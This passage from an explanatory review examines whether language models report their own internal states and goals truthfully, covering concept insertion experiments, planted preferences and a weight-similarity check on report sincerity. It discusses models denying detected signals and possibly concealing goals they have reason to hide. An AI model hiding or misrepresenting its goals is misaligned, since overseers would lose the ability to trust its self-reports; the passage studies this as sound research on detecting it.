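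Concept insertion has produced a clearer case of information that a model contains but doesn't report. Lederman and Mahowald examined how strongly their models' middle layers favoured "yes" over "no" in trials where the models denied noticing anything. The ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an inserted concept, but the last layers suppressed it. Developers train models in how to talk about themselves, so the suppression could come from a habit of denying inner thoughts rather than from deception. According to Singh and colleagues, Uzay Macar and colleagues raised detection reports in one model by about 75% while leaving its underlying computation largely intact. Whether a model reports a signal may therefore depend on its tendency to report as well as on whether the signal is there.

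MASK would treat a consistent denial as the model's belief, so it couldn't show whether the denial was sincere. Better introspection wouldn't guarantee sincerity either. Anthropic points out that a model that understands its own thinking better might learn to misrepresent or conceal it.

### Whether a planted goal is a fair test

Planting a preference in a model gives researchers a known fact to check its reports against and lets them rule out lucky guesses. This is a good way to test whether accurate self-report is possible. But developers mostly want to know about goals that nobody planted, and these may differ in ways that affect the report.

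A planted preference comes from a concentrated set of examples and is usually simple and recent. The condo weights were also preferences that a model used on Macbeth's behalf, which may not work like the model's own goals. A goal that emerged gradually from a vast body of text might be harder to express as five numbers, and the model might have a reason to hide it. A model has no such reason to hide a preference for high ceilings, so accurate reports of that preference are not evidence that it would be sincere about a goal it had reason to hide.

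Where training stores a preference also affects whether the model can report it. Atkinson and colleagues found that the largest Qwen3 model's preferences moved to earlier layers as its reports became accurate. A 14-billion-parameter model that couldn't report its preferences after ordinary training reported them much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suspect that the parts of the network that put information into words can use only what is available early enough. Nobody chooses where an unplanned goal is stored, so a model that reports a planted goal well may still be unable to report an unplanned one. Failing to report a planted goal doesn't prove that a model can't report others, but it gives developers little reason to rely on the model's reports.

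Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with untrained preferences comes closest to a fair test, because it inferred the preferences from the models' choices instead of training them in. However, it lacks the comparison that Blandfort and Pawar used. If a second model also reached a correlation of 0.71 when asked what weights GPT-4o gives to the features of a breakfast cereal, GPT-4o's result would show only general knowledge of how cereals are chosen, not self-knowledge. If the second model did much worse, that would be strong evidence that GPT-4o has access to its own preferences.

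Researchers could also look inside the model for a common cause of the behaviour and the report. Atkinson and colleagues compared 64 models that all made good choices, 32 whose reports were accurate and 32 whose reports weren't. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to its choices and to its reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. Similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate group and 0.08 in the other. This method doesn't require anyone to read the reports, so it would work even on reports in a language the researchers didn't understand.

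The two groups' scores overlap, however. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a cut-off of 0.2 would accept about 70% of the accurate models and about 12% of the inaccurate ones. An accurate model with a low score might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but come from a separate mechanism. The researchers could tell that the similarity score was related to accuracy only because they had planted the preferences and could check the reports against the models' choices.
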